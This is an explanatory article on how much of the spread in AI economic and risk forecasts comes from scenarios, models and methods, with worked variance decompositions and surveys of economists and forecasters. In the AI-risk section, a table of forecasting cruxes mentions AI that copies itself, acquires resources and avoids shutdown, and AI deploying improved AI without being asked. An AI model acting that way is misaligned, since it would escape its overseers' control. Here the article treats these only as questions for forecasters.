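# How Much of the Uncertainty in AI Impact Forecasts Comes from Models, Scenarios and Methods

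## What is being divided and how the shares are calculated

AI impact forecasts are estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth, jobs, wages or safety in the coming years. Banks, international organisations, academic economists and AI researchers publish them, most often for the growth of output or productivity over roughly a decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how many percentage points AI would add to annual growth, and the highest is more than 400 times the lowest. The lowest, 0.07, is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest, 30, is from a simulation model by the research institute Epoch AI.

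The two figures measure slightly different things. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Epoch's is for world output, and its 30 percent is the model's total growth rate, not an addition to a baseline. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Still, the differences in definition explain little of the gap. Twelve of the fourteen estimates are below 3 points, and even these differ by a factor of up to forty.

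Forecasters may disagree because they assume different AI progress, or because they translate the same progress into different economic effects. They may also collect, combine and report their numbers in different ways. Knowing which of these matters most would show whether better measurement of AI, better economics or better surveys would do more to narrow the range of forecasts. Statisticians can estimate each source's share of the total uncertainty. Most of their methods come from climate science and engineering, and need care when applied to AI.

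### Scenario, model, input, structure and method

A *scenario* is a stated path of AI progress that a forecaster takes as given. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, describes three scenarios for the United States. By 2030, AI is used for 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. Annual economic growth in 2030 is then 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent respectively, compared with 2 percent without AI. Each growth figure is a conditional forecast, which holds only if its scenario comes true, and the paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

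A *model* is the set of equations or causal steps that turns assumptions into effects. *GATE* (Erdil and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 30 percent figure, has three linked modules. The first covers how AI develops through investment in computing power and better algorithms, the second converts that computing power into the share of tasks that are automated, and the third converts automation into economic output. Part of that output then goes back into AI investment.

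*Inputs*, or parameters, are the numbers a forecaster feeds into a model. One input in the model of Korinek and colleagues is the elasticity of capital supply, which measures how much the supply of machines, buildings and computers increases when the return on them rises. They set it at 3 and also tried other values.

*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about a model's equations. Korinek and colleagues, for example, leave out some of the feedback between automated research and further automation. They note that their model therefore cannot produce the explosive acceleration that some other growth models allow. Changing the inputs would not produce it, because the equations omit that feedback.

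*Method* covers how a forecast is produced and reported. Besides choosing their own scenarios, Korinek and colleagues polled 10,980 US adults on what they expect of AI and ran the 3,259 complete sets of answers through the model. The median respondent's answers put output in 2030 at 8.6 percent above its path without AI, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The equations were the same for everyone, so the range comes from whom the team asked and what it asked them. Method also includes how published numbers are adjusted later. To put nine forecasts on one chart, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies growth rates for the whole world to US output, takes the middle of any range, and assumes 2 percent baseline growth where a forecast gives only the growth added by AI.

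The boundaries between these terms are partly conventional. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI progresses faster and displaced workers find it harder to change occupation. Another economist could reasonably treat the difficulty of changing occupation as a model input, which would reduce the scenario's share of the spread.

### Where the division comes from

Climate researchers had many models and scenarios well before AI forecasters did. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) used 15 global climate models, each run under the same three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. It divided the spread of the 45 temperature predictions among three sources. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions. Model uncertainty comes from models responding differently to the same emissions. Internal variability is the natural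 fluctuation of the climate, which can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so.

To separate internal variability, model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty, they fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated the scatter around the curves as internal variability. For each year, they calculated the model term by measuring how far apart the models were within each emissions path and averaging over the three paths. The scenario term was the distance between the average curves of the three paths.

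The shares changed greatly with the time horizon. Internal variability made up 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty in most regions for the coming decade. Differences between models dominated almost everywhere by the fourth decade, and the emissions path was the largest source over much of the globe by the ninth. The emissions path matters more later because the possible paths start from the same present and take time to separate, and the climate takes more time to respond.

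AI scenarios have a similar pattern built in. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same readings of AI capability and use in mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. A variance share therefore needs to be reported with its forecast year, because the same scenarios would account for a small share of the variance in forecasts for 2027 and a large share for 2030.

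In an economic forecast, the counterpart of internal variability is shocks such as recessions, financial crises, epidemics and wars. AI forecasts mostly omit them. Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles and financial disruptions, and they report most results as the gap between an economy with AI and the same economy without it, so a recession that hit both would largely cancel out. But shocks do affect the data used to check a forecast. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. The US unemployment rate peaked at slightly below 10 percent after the global financial crisis, and even a far smaller downturn would hide an effect the size of AI's in that scenario.

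Two limits of the climate work also apply to AI forecasts. First, Hawkins and Sutton measured spread (how far predictions are from each other) rather than skill (how far they are from what later happens), so a mistake shared by all the models would not show up in their results. Second, differences between models combine two sources of uncertainty that are hard to separate. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with newer simulations in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They note that climate models differ both in their equations and in the numbers inside those equations, and that the available runs do not allow the two to be properly separated. Two published AI forecasts usually differ in both ways too.

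### Splitting the variance

The quantity that all these methods divide is the variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its attraction is that it splits into parts that add up. If Y is the forecast and S the scenario, the law of total variance reads:

Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | S)) + Var(E(Y | S))

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The total variance equals the average variance within scenarios plus the variance between the scenario averages. The second term is how much the variance would fall, on average, if we learned which scenario would occur.

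An invented example with two scenarios and two models shows how this works. The numbers are percentage points of growth that AI adds each year.

| | Model A | Model B | Scenario average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rapid progress | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Model average | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose all four forecasts carry equal weight (other weights, or a scale other than percentage points, would give other shares). Their mean is 1.5, and they differ from it by −1.3, −0.9, −0.7 and 2.9. The squares of these differences are 1.69, 0.81, 0.49 and 8.41, which add up to 11.40. Dividing by four gives the total variance, 2.85. Model B's forecast under rapid progress alone accounts for nearly three quarters of it.

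The law of total variance splits the total variance into the variance between scenarios and the average variance within them. The scenario averages, 0.4 and 2.6, each lie 1.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between scenarios is 1.1² = 1.21. The models lie 0.2 on either side of their average in the slow scenario, a variance of 0.04, and 1.8 on either side in the rapid scenario, a variance of 3.24. The average of these two variances is 1.64, and 1.21 + 1.64 = 2.85, the total variance.

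Hawkins and Sutton's procedure would end here, with 42 percent of the variance attributed to the scenario and 58 percent to the model. But we can also apply the law of total variance beginning with the models. Their averages, 0.5 and 2.5, each lie 1.0 from the overall mean, so the variance between models is 1.00. The variance is 0.09 within model A and 3.61 within model B, an average of 1.85. The model's share is now 35 percent and the scenario's is 65 percent, up from 42, although the four numbers are the same.

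The difference is a piece of variance that belongs to neither source alone. Hawkins and Sutton assumed that their sources did not interact. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A simple, coherent framework for partitioning uncertainty in climate predictions*, dropped that assumption and used the analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique that gives the interaction a term of its own. For scenario s and model m it writes each forecast as a sum:

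Y(s, m) = overall mean + scenario effect(s) + model effect(m) + interaction(s, m)

In the example the scenario effect is −1.1 for slow progress and +1.1 for rapid progress. The model effect is −1.0 for A and +1.0 for B. If these effects simply added up, the four forecasts would have to be as follows:

| | Sum of mean and effects | Actual forecast | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, model A | 1.5 − 1.1 − 1.0 = −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
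| Slow progress, model B | 1.5 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Rapid progress, model A | 1.5 + 1.1 − 1.0 = 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Rapid progress, model B | 1.5 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Each leftover squared is 0.64, so the interaction variance is 0.64. The total variance of 2.85 therefore divides into 1.21 for the scenario (42 percent), 1.00 for the model (35 percent) and 0.64 for the interaction (22 percent). The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding.

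The interaction means that the effect of faster AI progress depends on which model is right. Moving from slow to rapid progress adds 0.6 points of growth in model A and 3.8 in model B. Model A might be one in which tasks that AI cannot do hold the economy back however good AI gets, and model B one in which extra output pays for more AI. The choice of model hardly matters under slow progress, when the two forecasts differ by only 0.4 points, but under rapid progress they differ by 3.6 points.

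In climate work the interaction can often be ignored. Yip and colleagues counted it as part of model uncertainty and found that it grew over the century, but their results largely agreed with earlier ones. Lehner and colleagues also judge that including it leads to similar conclusions. There is less reason to expect this for AI, where an input that looks minor in one scenario can matter much more in another. When Korinek and colleagues changed the elasticity of capital supply from 1 to infinity, the gain in output by 2030 rose by 3.6 percentage points in the substantial scenario, from 6.4 to 10.0 percent, and by 22 points in the extreme scenario, from 21.3 to 43.3 percent.

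### Changing the inputs of a single model

The same arithmetic works within one model, where it divides the uncertainty among the inputs instead of between scenario and model. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) distinguish uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain the prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs and assumptions that matter most to it.

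The most common form of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to a central value, moves one up or down, records how much the output changes, and resets that input before going on to the next. The method takes little computation and is easy to explain, and any change in the output has an obvious cause. However, it cannot detect interactions between inputs, because it never changes two at once.

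Testing one input at a time can miss most of the change in a forecast, as in the model of Korinek and colleagues. The productivity gain in that model depends on the product of three inputs: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks on which people use it, and the gain on each task (in logarithms). For 2030, the modest scenario sets these at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.30, which gives a product of 0.012. The extreme scenario sets them at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.80, which gives 0.24, twenty times as large. Raising each input to its extreme value while keeping the other two at their modest values adds 0.018, 0.024 and 0.020 to the product, or 0.062 in all. Raising all three together adds 0.228. One-at-a-time testing would therefore account for little more than a quarter of the change, even though no input more than triples.

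The problem gets worse with more inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof of how inefficient it is to move one input at a time. If two inputs can each vary within a range, their possible combinations form a square, and the points reached by moving one input at a time from the centre all lie within the circle inside that square, which covers 79 percent of it. With three inputs, the square becomes a cube and the circle a ball, which fills 52 percent of the cube. With ten inputs, the ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the space, so a modeller who moves them singly leaves 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016).

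Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, then draws one value at random from each distribution, runs the model and records the result. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of the output, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. The modeller can also use the results to calculate how much of the variance comes from each input.

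The usual measure is the Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It has two versions. For an input X and an output Y, the first-order index is:

first-order index of X = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y)

The top of the fraction is the "between" term from the law of total variance, with an input where the scenario stood before. The index gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X and nothing else. The total index asks the reverse question, how much variance would remain if someone learned every input except X:

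total index of X = E(Var(Y | all inputs except X)) / Var(Y)

The total index includes every interaction involving X. If an input's two indices are equal, it does not interact with the others. If its total index is zero, the modeller can fix it at any value in its range without affecting the result. All this assumes that the inputs vary independently; correlated inputs need a different treatment.

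The four-cell example fits this scheme if we treat the scenario and the model as two inputs, each set by a coin toss. The scenario then has a first-order index of 0.42 and a total index of 0.65, and the model has 0.35 and 0.58. These match the shares found earlier by starting with one source or the other. The first-order indices add up to less than one because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to more than one because each includes it.

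*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computing power or more human researchers. In the model, this happens only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of computing power, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for six uncertain inputs and recorded 1 if the acceleration occurred and 0 if it did not. It occurred in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as the paper stresses.

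| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research inputs | 0.11 |
| Shape of the distribution of task lengths | 0.02 |
| How easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.02 |
| Share of progress due to software | 0.01 |
| Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete | 0.00 |

The six first-order indices sum to 0.61, so interactions make up the other 0.39. Tadepalli also calculated that the five inputs other than efficiency progress together account for 0.24 of the variance. The remaining 0.76 is the total index of efficiency progress, which is well above its first-order index of 0.45 because of the double condition. When efficiency improves too slowly, there is no acceleration whatever the other inputs are, and acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress. In the fifth with the fastest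 progress, it occurred in 85 percent of draws, and the outcome did depend on the other inputs.

The 0.45 is a share of the uncertainty within one set of equations. Tadepalli's model omits researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could hold back an acceleration, and the possibility that AI with better research judgement than any human could drive one. More draws would not show how much these omissions matter. Including structural uncertainty in the calculation requires building a rival model, running it on the same assumptions, and treating the choice between the two models as another uncertain input.

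Climate modelling centres run agreed scenarios, so Hawkins and Sutton could do this by keeping only the models with results for all three. That gave them results for every combination of 15 models and three scenarios. Published AI forecasts rarely cover every combination, since most teams run their own model on their own assumptions. Suppose that only two of the four forecasts in the invented example existed: model A under slow progress at 0.2 and model B under rapid progress at 4.4. They differ by 4.2 points. Changing the scenario first and the model second would assign 0.6 of those points, or 14 percent, to the scenario. Changing the model first would assign 3.8 points, or 90 percent, to the scenario. Nobody could calculate either figure, because each requires one of the two missing forecasts.

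## The view that assumptions about AI progress cause most of the spread

Tom Cunningham, the economist who collected the fourteen growth estimates, thinks the forecasters disagree about AI rather than economics. Most economists in his comparison expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. On this view, most of the gap would close if both groups made the same assumptions about what AI can do, because the low forecasts describe an economy in which AI tools help people with some of their tasks, and the high forecasts describe one in which machines can do nearly everything people do.

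### What the published forecasts assume about AI

Cunningham recorded each forecast's main assumptions next to its result. Five entries cover the range from Acemoglu's estimate to the *GATE* simulation. The three in between come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the bank Goldman Sachs, and Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Korinek and Suh define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

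| Forecast | How much work AI affects | Points of annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 10 percent of GDP, perhaps 15 percent within two decades | 0.15 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work | 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh | All tasks within 20 years | 18 |
| *GATE* | All tasks within decades | 30 |

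Korinek and Suh's figure and *GATE*'s are both total growth rates. They are the only forecasts above 3 points, and they come from the only two models in which AI ends up doing all the work.

Korinek and Suh are economists, so profession alone does not separate the high forecasts from the low ones. Anton Korinek appears in the table twice. In 2023, he and two co-authors estimated 2.8 points, assuming that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speed up innovation. A year later, he and Donghyun Suh assumed full automation and estimated 18 percent.

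Economists also disagree about diffusion, or how quickly firms adopt a technology that already works. Cunningham does not think this disagreement is the main cause of the gap, and the numbers in his table support him. Acemoglu assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks that AI could affect. If they automated all of those tasks, his estimate would rise a little more than fourfold, to about 0.3 points a year, which is still only a hundredth of the *GATE* figure.

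Cunningham also rules out substitutability as the main cause of the spread. Substitutability is how easily more output from one task can make up for too little from another. Where tasks substitute poorly, the tasks AI cannot do hold back the economy, so an economist who expects poor substitution will forecast less growth from the same AI. But Korinek and Suh assume poor substitution and still obtain 18 percent growth, because once AI can do every task, no human task remains to hold the economy back.

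If Cunningham is right, better measurement of AI would narrow the range of forecasts more than better economics would. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) listed five needs that kept coming up in conversations at an AI conference. Three of them concerned AI capabilities: more theory, more metrics, and models that explain capability growth in terms of its components.

This evidence is limited because any two published forecasts differ in scenario, model and author at once. Acemoglu and the *GATE* team make different assumptions about AI progress, use different equations and come from different fields. These differences may also be related, since a researcher who expects full automation has more reason to build a model that can represent it.

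If AI could affect every task and firms automated all of them, with the same average saving in labour costs of 27 percent, Acemoglu's estimate would rise to about 15 percent over ten years, or 1.5 points a year. This is about twenty times his published figure but less than a tenth of Korinek and Suh's. The rest of the gap has to come from larger savings on each task, which is also an assumption about AI, or from a different model of the economy.

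One way around the problem is to ask the same people about both AI progress and its effects. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) did this and found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects, which contradicts Cunningham. Another way is to run a single model under several scenarios.

### One model under several scenarios

Korinek and Suh divide human work into small tasks that differ in complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. People can do all of these tasks, but at any moment machines can do only those below a certain threshold of complexity. The threshold rises exponentially, much as computing power has. How quickly machines take over therefore depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

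In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year without ever reaching zero. In the two AGI scenarios, complexity has a limit, and the automation threshold reaches it after 20 years in one and 5 years in the other. Korinek and Suh took these timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The equations, the starting capital and all the economic inputs are the same in every scenario.

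Growth in the business-as-usual scenario is limited by the pace of automation. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Because the tasks substitute poorly for one another, extra machines add less and less to output unless they can also take on new tasks. In the long run, wages grow at the rate of automation divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5:

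wage growth = 0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02

That is 2 percent a year, and output grows at about the same rate, close to that of advanced economies over the past century.

Labour is scarce in this economy until the automated share of tasks exceeds K / (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. At the start, K is 4.6 and L is 1, so the threshold is 82 percent, and 61 percent of tasks are automated. Investment raises K and therefore the threshold, so whether labour stays scarce depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

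In the AGI scenarios automation wins. Too few human-only tasks are left to occupy everyone, so some people work alongside machines on tasks that machines do equally well. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and wages collapse to what a machine earns. Output follows a simpler equation:

Y = A(K + L)

Here A is productivity, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. Each additional unit of capital now adds half a unit of output a year, however much capital there already is. The diminishing returns that limited growth before have gone. Households reinvest part of the extra output, the new capital produces more output, and they reinvest part of that too. Growth settles at a rate that depends on A, on how fast capital wears out (δ, 10 percent a year), on how impatient households are (ρ, 4 percent a year) and on how strongly they prefer steady consumption (η, set at 2):

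growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

Both AGI scenarios end with this growth rate of 18 percent a year, nine times the business-as-usual rate. They differ in when growth speeds up, which matters a lot for a ten-year forecast. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

A fourth scenario combines the two patterns. AI automates a large block of tasks quickly, but there are always harder ones left to automate. Wages collapse at first, then start to rise again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up and labour is scarce once more.

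In a later paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. Comparing these scenarios gives the clearest support for Cunningham's view, because they share the same model and authors. It also makes the view more specific, since two forecasters could agree on how fast computing power will grow and still differ ninefold on long-run growth if only one of them thinks that some human tasks will always be too complex for machines.

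However, the distribution can also reflect assumptions about society. Korinek and Suh note that a task may stay with people because society chooses not to automate it, as might happen with some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about AI and still pick different scenarios.

The size of the effect also depends on the economic assumptions. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth after full automation would be 8 percent, while long-run wage growth under business as usual would still be 2 percent. Changing the equations can matter even more. The AI scenario makes a ninefold difference in Korinek and Suh's main model, but when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, full automation leads to stagnation instead of 18 percent growth.

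### Scenario exercises by official bodies

International organisations have also run single models under several scenarios, with much narrower results. Cunningham summarises three such exercises.

In 2024, the OECD estimated that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth in its main scenarios, a 2.4-fold range. These scenarios varied the elasticity of substitution and the movement of resources between industries, so the range mostly reflects economic assumptions rather than assumptions about AI progress.

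In 2025, the OECD extended the method to all G7 economies, using pessimistic, baseline and optimistic scenarios. For countries where AI affects a large part of the economy, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the gain in labour productivity growth ranged from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, slightly more than a threefold difference. Gains in several other G7 countries were up to 50 percent smaller.

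In 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1 percent in total over five years. Its results varied widely between scenarios and countries. In one scenario, it left the technology unchanged but assumed that regulation would halve AI's reach in the tasks, occupations and industries the regulation covers, which cut the overall gain by more than 30 percent.

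None of these exercises included full automation. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues go much further and produce a much wider spread, with growth in 2030 ranging from 2.4 to 15.4 percent. Supporters of Cunningham's view can point out that official forecasts agree with each other because they all assume limited AI. But how much spread the scenarios cause depends largely on which ones the modeller chooses, which is a problem for the claim that they cause "most" of it. A modeller who leaves out full automation will find that AI progress matters much less.

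### A test on forecasts of AI risk

Forecasts of the danger from AI differ even more than forecasts of growth. If assumptions about AI progress were the main reason, people who expect catastrophe and people who do not should disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, and their forecasts of the danger should be closer when they assume the same progress.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together two such groups, with 11 sceptics in one and 11 people concerned about AI in the other (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

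The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls, many with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

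The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly differed on whether powerful AI would exist by 2100, giving it median probabilities of 90 percent and 88 percent. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains.

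Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. The researchers collected forecasts on 37 versions of these questions, all but one due to be answered by 2030. They then calculated how much they could expect the answer to each question to narrow or widen the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the median expected change for some of the questions across all 121 possible pairs, as a percentage of each pair's disagreement.

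| Question | Expected change in the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Narrows by 5.4% |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions | Narrows by 2.8% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | Narrows by 1.6% |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls a hundredfold within a month | Narrows by 1.4% |
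| US growth averages at least 4 percent from 2023 to 2030 | Narrows by 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | Widens by 1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 | Widens by 5.3% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Widens by 10.3% |

Learning the answer to the question about evaluators was expected to narrow the disagreement most, reducing the gap for the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but they thought the chance of that was only 1 percent.

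Questions about AI's skill at coding, mathematics, robotics or forecasting each changed the disagreement by less than 3 percent in either direction. This is only weak evidence against the view that beliefs about AI progress drive the disagreement, because events before 2030 can provide only limited information about the risk by 2100, and the researchers did not ask how participants would react if several of the events happened together. Small separate effects do not rule out a large combined effect, which is also a limitation of testing a model by changing one input at a time.

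The question about world growth is a more direct test because it comes close to asking both groups to assume the same scenario. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. But when participants assumed such growth would happen, the median risk was still 26 percent in the concerned group and 0.5 percent among the sceptics. The gap in percentage points was about as wide as at the start of the project. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 50, so agreeing on the scenario would remove some of the disagreement on that scale but leave most of it.

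The participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Some argued that growth this fast would mean AI was under control, while others argued that AI able to produce so much growth could also do great harm. These disagreements are about how AI progress leads to harm, which in a risk forecast is part of the model, not the scenario.

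Other answers fit Cunningham's view better. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The two groups can therefore agree that powerful AI will probably exist by 2100 and still disagree widely about the pace of change. The sceptics expected robotics to lag, people to keep doing a long tail of tasks, and companies or governments to hold back some of the AI they could build. The last of these reasons concerns how society uses the technology rather than AI progress.

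The groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period and for a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes before 2100 at 35 percent, and the sceptics put it at 7.6 percent. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. Most of the disagreement about these outcomes was about when they would happen.

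The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so it cannot show what divides forecasters in general. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about the risk if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent when the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

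The project grew out of a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In that tournament too, the groups were closer on AI progress than on its consequences. Domain experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. On human extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, an eightfold difference.

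The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term forecasts against events up to mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to trust one group's view of AI risk over the other's. As the questions for 2030 resolve, the institute plans to examine whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

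## The view that disagreement about economic effects matters more

Economists asked to assume that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 still forecast US growth of only a little over 3 percent a year. This result comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the March 2026 survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 co-authors. They conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will exist, the reverse of Cunningham's claim.

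Karger and colleagues described three scenarios and asked every respondent how likely each was and how the economy would perform in it, so they could measure disagreement about AI progress separately from disagreement about its effects.

### The respondents and the questions

The team contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. After removing people who did not meet the criteria, the team had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations). Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the US public also took part. Everyone answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

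The economists were younger and more European than the pool Karger and colleagues had drawn them from, and 26 percent had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57 percent of the pool. The team therefore gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists, with the largest weight about 13 times the smallest. The reweighting lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. In the same scenario, it lowered their 2050 forecast of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 58 to 55 percent. The other groups have no such weights, so their results describe only the people who took part.

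The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. The table lists some of the milestones for the end of 2030, with the average probability economists gave each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
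| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories make fast improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home, faster than most people |
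| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay adoption. An ability counts only if AI matches a human professional on cost and reliability.

Respondents then forecast growth, labour force participation, wealth inequality and other outcomes, both in each scenario and "unconditionally", meaning that they took all their uncertainty about AI into account. For some outcomes, they also gave a range that they thought the result had a 10 percent chance of falling below and a 10 percent chance of exceeding, but only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario.

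### What economists expect in each scenario

The median economist expects US growth to average 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. The median forecast is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid. For the late 2040s, the median in the rapid scenario is 3.5 percent among economists, 4.0 among superforecasters and 5.3 among AI experts. US growth averaged about 4 percent during the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973, so most economists think growth would not exceed that rate even if AI were better than people at most tasks.

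Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centres, or expected an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. None of these reasons depends much on how good AI gets, and Karger and colleagues treat them as support for their conclusion.

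Economists who think rapid AI progress is more likely do not forecast much more growth. Those who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability had a median unconditional growth forecast of 2.6 percent, against 2.2 percent for the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped widely. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group forecast slightly less growth, 3.3 percent against 3.5 percent.

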